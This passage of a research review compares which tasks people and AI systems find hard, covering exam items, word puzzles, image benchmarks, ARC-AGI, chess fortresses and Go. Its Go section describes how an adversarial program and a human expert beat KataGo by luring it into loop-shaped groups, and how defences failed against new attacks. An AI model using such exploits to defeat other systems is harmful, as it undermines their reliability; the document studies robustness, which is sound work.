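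The guesses were also only weakly related to the model's own mistakes. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder for students about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection, but the models were rating difficulty for students, not for themselves. A model could correctly predict both that it was likely to fail a question and that students would find it easy.

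*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested only this kind of guess, on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam, the ENEM. With the best prompt for each of ten models, the rank correlation between guessed and official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The models usually underestimated difficulty, including in 92% of their largest errors. On a scale from 1 to 10, always guessing the average difficulty gave a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's.

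Judging difficulty was also harder for the models than it would be for a teacher with the exam paper, because Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced the pictures with written descriptions, some of which contained mistakes. In mathematics, students found questions with pictures easier than those without, but the models rated the two kinds about equally difficult. A model that saw only a description of a graph may have had no way to tell that the graph helps.

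These results matter to anyone who wants a model to write exams. Brant and colleagues didn't compare the questions the models got wrong with the ones students got wrong, so the results aren't evidence that the questions that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for students.

### Words that people find and models miss

The most precise human data come from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle that gives players seven letters and asks them to list every word of at least four letters that uses only those letters and includes a particular one. Letters can repeat. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to language models. They knew what share of 10,000 players had found each valid word.

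Seven models were tested in 39 configurations, which differed in how much the model could write and whether it reasoned first. Models tended to miss the words that people missed more often. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.30 for four of the five Qwen3 models, 0.36 for the fifth, 0.41 for GPT-5 mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each configuration tried each puzzle only once, so noise will have lowered these figures. If a model's true chances of finding the words were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an observed 0.42 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.7.

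The words in this table were exceptions. Over 80% of players found each one, but nearly all the model attempts missed them.

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

Part of the explanation is that the models were weak. Thirty of the 39 configurations used Qwen3 models, and the best of those found only 23% of valid words. Claude Haiku and GPT-5 mini found 57% and 68% at their best settings, but they must have missed words like "loll" too. "Loll" was a valid answer in three puzzles, which makes 117 attempts across all configurations, and only about two succeeded. Even if both successes came from these stronger models, they would have found the word in only about 2 of their 27 attempts.

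Tuck and Verma suggest that models miss valid words with unusual spellings because they rely too much on how plausible a sequence of letters looks. They present this as a hypothesis they didn't test. A simpler explanation may be that the models used each letter only once, as in an ordinary anagram, even though the prompt said that letters could be reused. All ten of the words listed as systematic failures repeat at least one letter.

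Players also had hints that the models lacked. The puzzle's website offers a table of the remaining words by first letter and length, and a list of how many begin with each pair of letters. Someone who knows that one four-letter word starting with "da" is left will probably think of "data". These hints may explain some of the exceptions, and also why word length affected players less than models. Players' success fell by a factor of 1.3 from four-letter words to words of seven or more letters, while the models' fell by factors of 1.5 to more than 71.

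### Marking and translating

Other language tasks have no simple count of right answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, the meta-analysis of models that mark pupils' short answers, combined 890 results but covered only ten exam questions. It found no link between human and model difficulty, but with so few questions this is weak evidence that none exists. One case does show how the two can differ.

The question asked pupils to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from a story. Human markers agreed with each other more closely on this question than on any other, at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's agreement with them was about 0.50. Some pupils wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", and models often accepted these as traits, although frustration is a passing emotion and helping is an action. The question was easy for people to mark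 and hard for models to mark, but this doesn't show how hard it was to answer.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) compares four translation systems with human translators. Human raters scored each translation, and a text counted as harder for a translator if that translator's version scored lower. The paper measures agreement on difficulty with Kendall's tau, the share of text pairs that two translators' scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.11 to 0.14 between the human translators and each system, and 0.15 to 0.22 between systems.

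The systems agreed with each other slightly more than with a person, but agreement was low throughout. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which agreed the most, ranked only about 61% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Most of the translations were also nearly perfect, so the texts differed little in measured difficulty. Most importantly, the comparison includes only one human translation of each text. Two human translators might agree with each other no more than a human agrees with GPT-4, in which case the gap would not show a difference between people and models.

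### Comparing people and chatbots of equal ability

Exam designers have a method for finding questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group, which they use mainly to check for bias. For example, a mathematics problem with complicated wording may be unfair to students who are still learning the language. If those students do worse on it, the designers need to know whether the cause is the wording or weaker mathematics in general. To find out, they compare people with the same overall ability, usually measured by their scores on all the other questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability.

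In this example with invented numbers, students and chatbots take the same exam. The table gives the share who answer one question correctly.

| Score on the other questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 64% |

Suppose 60% of low-scoring students and 40% of low-scoring chatbots answer a question correctly, as do 80% of high-scoring students and 64% of high-scoring chatbots. If 90% of the students are low scorers and 90% of the chatbots are high scorers, about 62% of each group answers correctly. The question then seems equally hard for both groups, even though chatbots do worse than students at each level of ability. The students' odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the chatbots' at both levels (1.5 versus 0.67 for low scorers, and 4 versus 1.78 for high scorers). Under a common guideline, any ratio of 2 or more is a large effect.

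Logistic regression does the same thing without dividing people into levels:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

The group is coded as 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. In the example, c is −0.81, the natural logarithm of 1/2.25, and d is zero because the ratio is the same at both levels. If d isn't zero, the gap between the groups changes with ability.

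DIF is a way to test, one question at a time, the one-parameter IRT model's assumption that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. But it only detects questions that are hard for a group compared with the rest of the exam, so it would detect nothing if chatbots improved on every question by the same amount.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a 22-question high school chemistry test and the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam. They had answers from 931 students on the chemistry test and over 4,800 people on the entrance exam questions. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

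Logistic regression flagged ten chemistry questions, four unexpectedly easy for chatbots and six unexpectedly hard. It also flagged ten on the entrance exam, six unexpectedly easy and four unexpectedly hard. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people 50 times. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions, including one of the six that had seemed hard for chatbots. Answers to those three had little relation to students' scores on the rest of the test, so the researchers advise leaving such questions out.

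Student and chatbot success rates differed greatly on some chemistry questions. On one about conservation of mass, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot attempts were correct. On one about gas volumes, the figures were 78% and 37%. The success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues report for the 22 questions give a rank correlation of only about 0.04. With so few questions, the true value could easily be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.45, so the result is consistent with the moderate correlations on the SAT and the English exam.

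The chatbot results also combine older and newer versions, which formed two separate clusters of ability, so the pooled rates don't describe any single model. Each chatbot received the whole test as one file and returned a list of answers, which may have made long calculations harder than if the questions had been given one at a time.

Two chemistry experts tried to explain the differences. They thought that chatbots did well where applying a formal rule avoids a common misconception, such as the belief that table salt is made of neutral atoms, and badly on diagrams of dissolved particles, subtle wording and calculations with many steps. These explanations are plausible, but the experts already knew which group each question favoured. They also didn't examine the questions that showed no difference, some of which may have had diagrams or long calculations too.

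## Do the orderings reverse on images and simple puzzles?

On exams, questions that people find harder tend to be somewhat harder for models too. The clearest measured reversal comes from much simpler tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or listing the capital letters in a sentence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that Google published in November, gave tasks like these to 18 models and to human raters. Across 19 kinds of task, the models tended to do best where people made the most mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and the models'.

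### How Google chose the prompts

The researchers wrote each starting prompt to test one basic skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The prompt also had to be simple and require no special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising. They then wrote variants of each prompt that changed the names or the layout without changing the task, and again kept only those that some model failed. This gave them 315 groups of prompts.

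Four people tried each starting prompt with pen and paper, but without a calculator, web search or AI. They gave the right answer 80.3% of the time. All four solved about half of the prompts, and three of the four solved another 29%. The researchers dropped the rest, along with prompts that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of these right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would solve all four prompts in a group four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

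If Astra's mistakes were random, then with its single-try accuracy of 97.8%, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It does better than that because its mistakes are concentrated in about 2% of the prompts, which it fails almost every time, and it rarely fails the others.

The 85.8% has no human equivalent, because nobody asked the raters to try a prompt repeatedly or to solve the variants. On a single try, the raters got 90.8% of the final starting prompts right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on the full test, although the researchers had already removed the prompts that people found hardest.

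Most of the models' remaining mistakes involve images. One AI judge classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second classed 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped little with these. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score on the 16-answer standard by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points for vision.

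### Does the −0.64 show a reversal?

People got 76% of the mathematical and symbolic prompts right and 84% of the vision prompts, while the models got 98% and 83%. With 19 kinds of task, a standard approximation gives the correlation of −0.64 a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.85 to −0.25, so the negative sign is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation, through the selection effect that Narayanan describes. Every candidate prompt had to make some model fail. By mid-2026 leading models were very good at text, so a text prompt that one of them would miss may have had to be unusually fiddly, and people also make mistakes on fiddly prompts. On one prompt, three of the four raters left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. With images, a picture that people find trivial could be enough to make a model fail. People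 would then do worse on the text prompts than on the images even if they found ordinary tasks of both kinds equally easy. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected tasks to expose models' blind spots, and that the test isn't a sample of everyday questions.

The two sets of scores also come from different sets of prompts. The human scores cover all 315 candidates, but the model scores cover only the 136 starting prompts in the final test. People did worst on logical deduction, for example, and only two groups of logical deduction prompts were kept. The researchers checked that five models showed the same order of broad categories on all 315 candidates, but they had chosen the final prompts based on those same models' failures.

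Kelly and colleagues also compared individual prompts. Models got 89% right on prompts that all four raters had solved, and 93% on prompts that three had solved, so the prompts that seemed easier for people were no easier for models. But this comparison had little chance of finding a relationship, because the two groups of prompts may differ very little in how hard they are for people. If 80% of people can solve a prompt, there is a 41% chance that all four raters solve it and the same chance that exactly three do.

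The test gives better evidence that models resemble each other. In one group of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three combined, though the researchers had checked that all four had the same logic. Something about the variant made it harder for models from several companies, but no rater tried it, so it might have been harder for people as well.

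### Other tests of what people find easy

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2,876 questions about images as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation". Three annotators had to answer each question correctly, and the text alone could not be enough to work out the answer. The researchers then removed questions that models had already mastered.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of the questions at least once in three tries. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. One of these asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. People can do this if they are patient, and the annotators could zoom in. "Easy" here means that people get the right answer, even if it takes them a while.

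All three annotators solved every question in *HumanSightBench*, so it has no human difficulty ordering. It can show that models fail at things people can do, but not whether models fail more often on the questions people find harder.

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) present ActiveVision, a test with 17 tasks of five items each. They chose kinds of task that require a viewer to keep looking back at the image, an ability they suspected models lacked, but they didn't choose individual items by whether models failed them. In one task, the viewer follows a rope through its crossings and lists the labels along the way. In another, the viewer counts separate loops in a tangle.

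In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1% on ActiveVision, taking about 34 seconds per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. When models could write and run their own image-processing code, the best result rose to 50.6%, but it took almost 14 minutes per item. None of the three systems tested this way ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

This is a very large gap in ability, but we can learn little from it about the ordering. All three people got every item right on 11 of the 17 tasks. The six models together got 5.5% of their answers right on those 11 tasks, and 6.7% on the six tasks where at least one person made a mistake. With so few correct answers from models and so few mistakes by people, the data are consistent with either a weak positive or a weak negative relationship between human and model accuracy.

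The 10.6% probably understates what current models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, are both newer than GPT-5.5. On *HumanSightBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. Counting improved much less, from 10.7% to 27.5%.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known puzzles of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, use the coloured grids from the study of thinking time. The third, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

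People don't find all of these puzzles easy. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public tasks of the first version to 1,729 online workers. About 11 people tried each task, and each person had three attempts at it. The average success rate was 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 evaluation tasks. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, but only 22 of the evaluation tasks were solved by everyone who tried them.

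*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people tested candidate tasks for the second version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, tested the third version on 486 members of the public. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each game, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. A game that 10% of people can finish would have about a one in four chance of qualifying.

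The foundation's results table gave these scores for some recent models as of 20 November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

So the leading models in ARC Prize's table have nearly mastered puzzles that the foundation designed to be hard for AI. In March, the best score on the third version was 0.5%.

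Scores on that version depend on the number of moves as well as on success. At each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. We therefore can't infer from the 0.5% how many levels the model completed. The baseline is also fairly demanding, because it comes only from people who finished the level.

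How hard these games are for a model can also depend on whether the software around it preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with that software at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

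The first two versions have the same order of difficulty for people and models. People take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second, and every model with both scores in ARC Prize's table does better on the first. The 2024 paper *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* sorted 82 tasks from the first version by how hard people judged them to be, and found that language models generally did worse on the harder ones. That comparison relies on people's judgements instead of their success rates, and the models are now old, but neither result suggests a reversal.

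Models may score high on the grids partly because their training included similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation takes this as a sign that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC data.

### Error consistency

Tests that don't select images by whether models fail them are better suited to comparing the two orderings. Researchers often do this with error consistency, which measures how far two solvers miss the same images, beyond the overlap expected by chance. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it for comparing people with neural networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

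κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated and their accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 90 right, their expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The table shows how κ depends on how many images both miss.

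| Images both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Here κ can't exceed 0.62, even if the person also misses every image the model misses. It can't fall below −0.15 either, so a small negative value could mean that they share no mistakes at all. A model that is never wrong gets a κ of 0, because it has no mistakes to compare. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that κ also doesn't account for which wrong answer each solver gave. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a teapot, κ counts that as a shared mistake.

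On deliberately distorted photographs, *LAION-C* (2025) found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, similar to earlier results. The paper stresses that these values are far below 1 and that people and models still behave quite differently. But the values are all positive, so people and models missed the same images more often than chance would predict.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people from an earlier study on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared as many mistakes with people as people share with each other, as measured by κ. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the value between people, which is still substantial agreement about which silhouettes are hard.

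Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy doesn't make a model's mistakes more human, and they say the gap isn't an artefact of the measure. The formula gives some reason to doubt the second point, because κ has to approach 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Some of the 30 models may therefore score below the human value just because they make few mistakes. The four exceptions show that a model can be more accurate than people and still reach the human value, but they don't show that a nearly perfect model could.

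### Images from ordinary benchmarks

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, drew 96 questions at random from each of ten existing image benchmarks, reduced each question to two possible answers, and gave all 960 to 20 models and 120 people. At least one of the benchmarks, MMVP, focuses on visual patterns that are difficult for models, so the sample should favor questions that people get right and models get wrong.

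People answered 518 questions correctly when they saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Only two of these questions were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. But guessing hides some of the models' difficulties. On a question with two options, eleven models guessing at random would give nine or more wrong answers only about 3% of the time. The result therefore rules out a large group of easy questions that strong models reliably get wrong, but it doesn't rule out a group on which they are merely unsure.

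There were more exceptions in the other direction. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models, about three-quarters of these came from three benchmarks that make up 30% of the questions. Many of these questions may depend on small details in large photographs, which people couldn't enlarge.

Kang and colleagues also compared mistakes question by question. Models that process the image and the question together, as chatbots do, shared more mistakes with people than their accuracy alone would predict. On average, the overlap was greatest with people who could look at the image for as long as they liked, and smaller with people who saw it for only 80 milliseconds before they read the question.

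Viewing conditions made a large difference to people's accuracy, which was 66.9% after the brief glimpse and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. The effect could be larger on single questions. One person in six solved one caption question after a glimpse, but all five who read the question first and had unlimited time got it right.

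The conditions may also explain why some published human scores are so high. On V\*, a benchmark about small details, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in this study scored only 60.6% even in the best condition, where guessing would give 50%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format. Still, a question that would take a few seconds on a larger screen may be impossible for someone who can't zoom in, so ranking these images by human difficulty would partly mean ranking them by the size of the detail.

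## Why superhuman game engines fail positions that people find easy

Games test more cleanly than images whether a solver that is far stronger overall also succeeds at everything weaker solvers find easy, because a chess position is the same on any screen and it is often possible to prove which moves win. The Stockfish project states that its chess engine is stronger than any human, even on old hardware. *PAWN* (2026) puts Stockfish 18's rating at 3692 and the original version's at 2747, so the original would probably win fewer than one game in 100 against version 18. Yet strong engines misjudge some positions that an average club player understands at a glance.

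### A fortress in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position in which one side can't win, however many extra pieces it has, because they can't get through. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a well-known example, which his institute published in 2017 as a puzzle that people could solve but computers could not.

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishops | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | none | none | none | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
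| Black | a6 | a5 | a4, b5 | e5, f4, g3 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black's queen, rooks and pawns are stuck on the left of the board, blocked by each other and by White's pawns. Black's king is stuck too, because White's pawn on c6 guards the only free square next to it. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares, so they can never capture White's pawns, which stand on light squares. White's king is also safe on light squares, and from any light square it can step diagonally to another. White can therefore draw by moving the king back and forth until fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

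White has seven legal moves at the start. The four king moves draw and the three pawn moves lose, although two of them capture a rook.

According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), engines choose a move by searching through possible continuations, evaluating the positions at the end, and picking the move whose continuation looks best. The side with extra pieces usually wins, so extra pieces count heavily in the evaluation. By the traditional count, Black is 29 pawns ahead in this position. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the engine Fritz 13 put Black's lead at 31.72 pawns and Houdini 5 put it at 24.91.

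Looking further ahead doesn't help the engine much, because twenty moves later Black still has all the extra pieces and the fifty-move draw is still thirty moves away. A person doesn't need to look ahead at all, because the argument about dark squares applies to every continuation.

The puzzle is hard for this method, but not for computers in general. As long as the pawns don't move, White's king and the three bishops can be arranged in at most about 130,000 ways. A post in *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, estimates that a program could work out the result of every arrangement in about a tenth of a second.

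Fritz 13 recognised the draw within seconds when there was one bishop, which allows at most about 1,300 arrangements, but it did not do so in a reasonable time when there were two. People should find these versions of the puzzle about equally easy, because the same argument works for one bishop or three.

But an engine can misjudge a position and still play it well. Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation, in which he concedes that the chess programs "played correctly and achieved a draw" while their scores showed Black winning. The engines therefore failed the puzzle only if the task was to say who was winning, not if it was to find a good move. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, contrasts the puzzle with a position he published in a computer magazine in 1992, in which White must give up even more material to draw. Engines chose the wrong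 plan in that position and lost.

Fortresses have also kept engines from winning real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game against Stockfish in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more on its neural network, escaped from a lost position by building a fortress. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored itself at +7. Its score stayed above +3, roughly a 99% chance of winning, for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw. The Spectator describes a similar game from April 2025, in which Leela gave up its queen to reach a position that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. Leela is also an engine, so these games are evidence of a weakness in Stockfish, not in machines generally.

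### Testing engines on Penrose positions

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) put together 53 positions from two Penrose puzzles, variations on them, and other fortresses. The program had to estimate each position's value, where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. An estimate within 0.25 of the correct value counted as a solution. In a second set of 15 puzzles, also chosen to defeat engines, the program had to find the right moves.

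The researchers tested whether a varied team does better than one strong player by comparing AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a version that contains ten players. One trained only to win, and the others also earned rewards for playing differently. The third set in the table comes from the puzzles that people find hardest on the chess site Lichess. Crystal is a variant of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses.

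| Program | Penrose set | Engine-defeating puzzles | Hard Lichess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 51.3% | 99.9% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 99.9% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% | 30.0% | 93.7% |
| Varied team: the player trained only to win | 50.3% | 42.2% | 96.1% |
| Varied team: the program picks a player | 49.7% | 42.2% | 97.8% |
| Varied team: at least one player is right | 54.7% | 53.3% | 98.6% |

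Using a variety of players helped only modestly on the Penrose set. If a position counts as solved when at least one of the ten players got it right, the group solved about five more positions than AlphaZero. But the program could not pick out the player that was right, and its choices did no better than the player trained only to win.

All these scores are worse than they look, because a program that always answered "draw" would probably have beaten every engine in the table. Sixteen of the first 20 positions in the set are draws, and most of the others are fortresses or blocked positions. The extra material pulled the engines' estimates in the wrong direction.

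Stockfish 15 solved nearly all the Lichess puzzles that people find hardest but only a little over half of the Penrose set. This suggests a reversal in difficulty, though Zahavy and colleagues didn't measure how often people solve the Penrose set. The claim that people find it easy rests on the simplicity of the argument and on general reports. The tasks also differ, since the Lichess puzzles require finding moves and the Penrose set requires judging a position's value. Stockfish had also already checked the solutions to the Lichess puzzles.

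Practising from the puzzle positions fixed the problem, but mainly for similar puzzles. A less heavily trained AlphaZero scored 3.6% on the Penrose set. When half of its practice games started from the puzzle positions, without the solutions, it scored 96.2%. Zahavy and colleagues then ran two tests, each on 17 positions held back from practice. AlphaZero got 88.2% right when it had practised on variations of the same puzzles. In the other test, the 17 positions were Penrose's original puzzle and its variations, and AlphaZero got only 11.8% right after practising on all the other puzzles.

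Stockfish has improved since then. In the notes for version 18, its developers write that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because it adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search. This is their own description, not a score on a test set, and the version 19 notes don't mention fortresses. Progress isn't steady. Blass, in *a bug in stockfish?*, posted a blocked position that Stockfish scored at −1.85 after searching about 1.3 billion positions. Another forum member replied that White is fine. The older Crystal 8 scored the position as level immediately, but the newer Crystal 9 did not.

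### The loop weakness in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search, whose size is measured in visits per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to build a large, loop-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. That confidence often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

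David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone without detecting when it has come full circle. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate a nearly dead loop of stones as very safe. This hypothesis fits, to some extent, with Wang and colleagues' finding that a few parts of one late layer responded very differently when a single stone broke the loop.

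The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings, that score would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo and make it the best Go player in the world, yet it loses to amateurs. No single number for each player's ability can fit these results, so they contradict the assumption behind one-parameter IRT that a stronger solver has a better chance on every item.

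A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

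Carrying out the attack took an expert, but KataGo fails at the defence, which is much easier. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with loops to start about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

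Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, a program and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program.

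| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with loops, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with loops, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with loops, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% in the first row comes from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other figures all come from loop attacks. The rows used different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

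Every defence worked against the attacks used to train it, but none stopped new attacks. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. The new loops differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. KataGo had learned to handle particular loops without learning what they have in common. To people, the differences are subtle and barely change how hard a loop is to defend against, so a player who has understood one loop can handle the rest.

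### Ladders

Go programs had an older problem with ladders, which programmers fixed in KataGo. A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a group that has only one escape move. After the escape, the attacker repeats the threat one step further along the diagonal, and the chase continues across the board. If the fleeing stones run into the edge or enemy stones, the attacker captures them. If they reach friendly stones, they escape, and the attacker is usually in serious trouble.

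A person can judge a ladder in Go by following its diagonal by eye to see what stands at the end. A program may have to account for a stone dozens of moves ahead. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs misjudged ladders even after thousands of simulated continuations per move. KataGo now has a separate hand-written routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. This solves the problem, but only because programmers knew about it and could write down the rule.

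Engines can also fail in long forced sequences, even when the rule for replying is simple. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black wins by connecting two groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. One missed reply loses the game, so a 1% chance of error on each of fifty replies would produce that result.

### Ordinary chess puzzles

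People looked for fortresses and loops because engines fail on them, so these cases can't show how the order of difficulty for people compares with the order for engines over ordinary positions. Lichess puzzle ratings provide a good human ordering. The site rates puzzles much as it rates players, treating each attempt as a contest between a person and a puzzle (*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 2026). A puzzle that defeats strong players gets a high rating.

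Difficulty is harder to measure for engines, because an engine that solves 99.9% of puzzles has almost no failures to rank. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) measured effort instead, by recording how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the final solution. This depth was the main part of a score for how counter-intuitive a puzzle is, which they tuned with human feedback. They then trained a program to compose high-scoring puzzles, and human experts rated these as more counter-intuitive than puzzles from books. Positions that need a deep search therefore seem to surprise people too, which is some evidence against a reversal of difficulty between people and engines. But people may still solve a puzzle that surprises them, and the result doesn't show how closely Stockfish's effort follows human ratings.

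Another limitation is that the choice of puzzles favours agreement. Feng and colleagues, like Lichess, used Stockfish to check that each puzzle has one clearly best solution, so a position that Stockfish misjudges is unlikely to become a puzzle, however easy people would find it.

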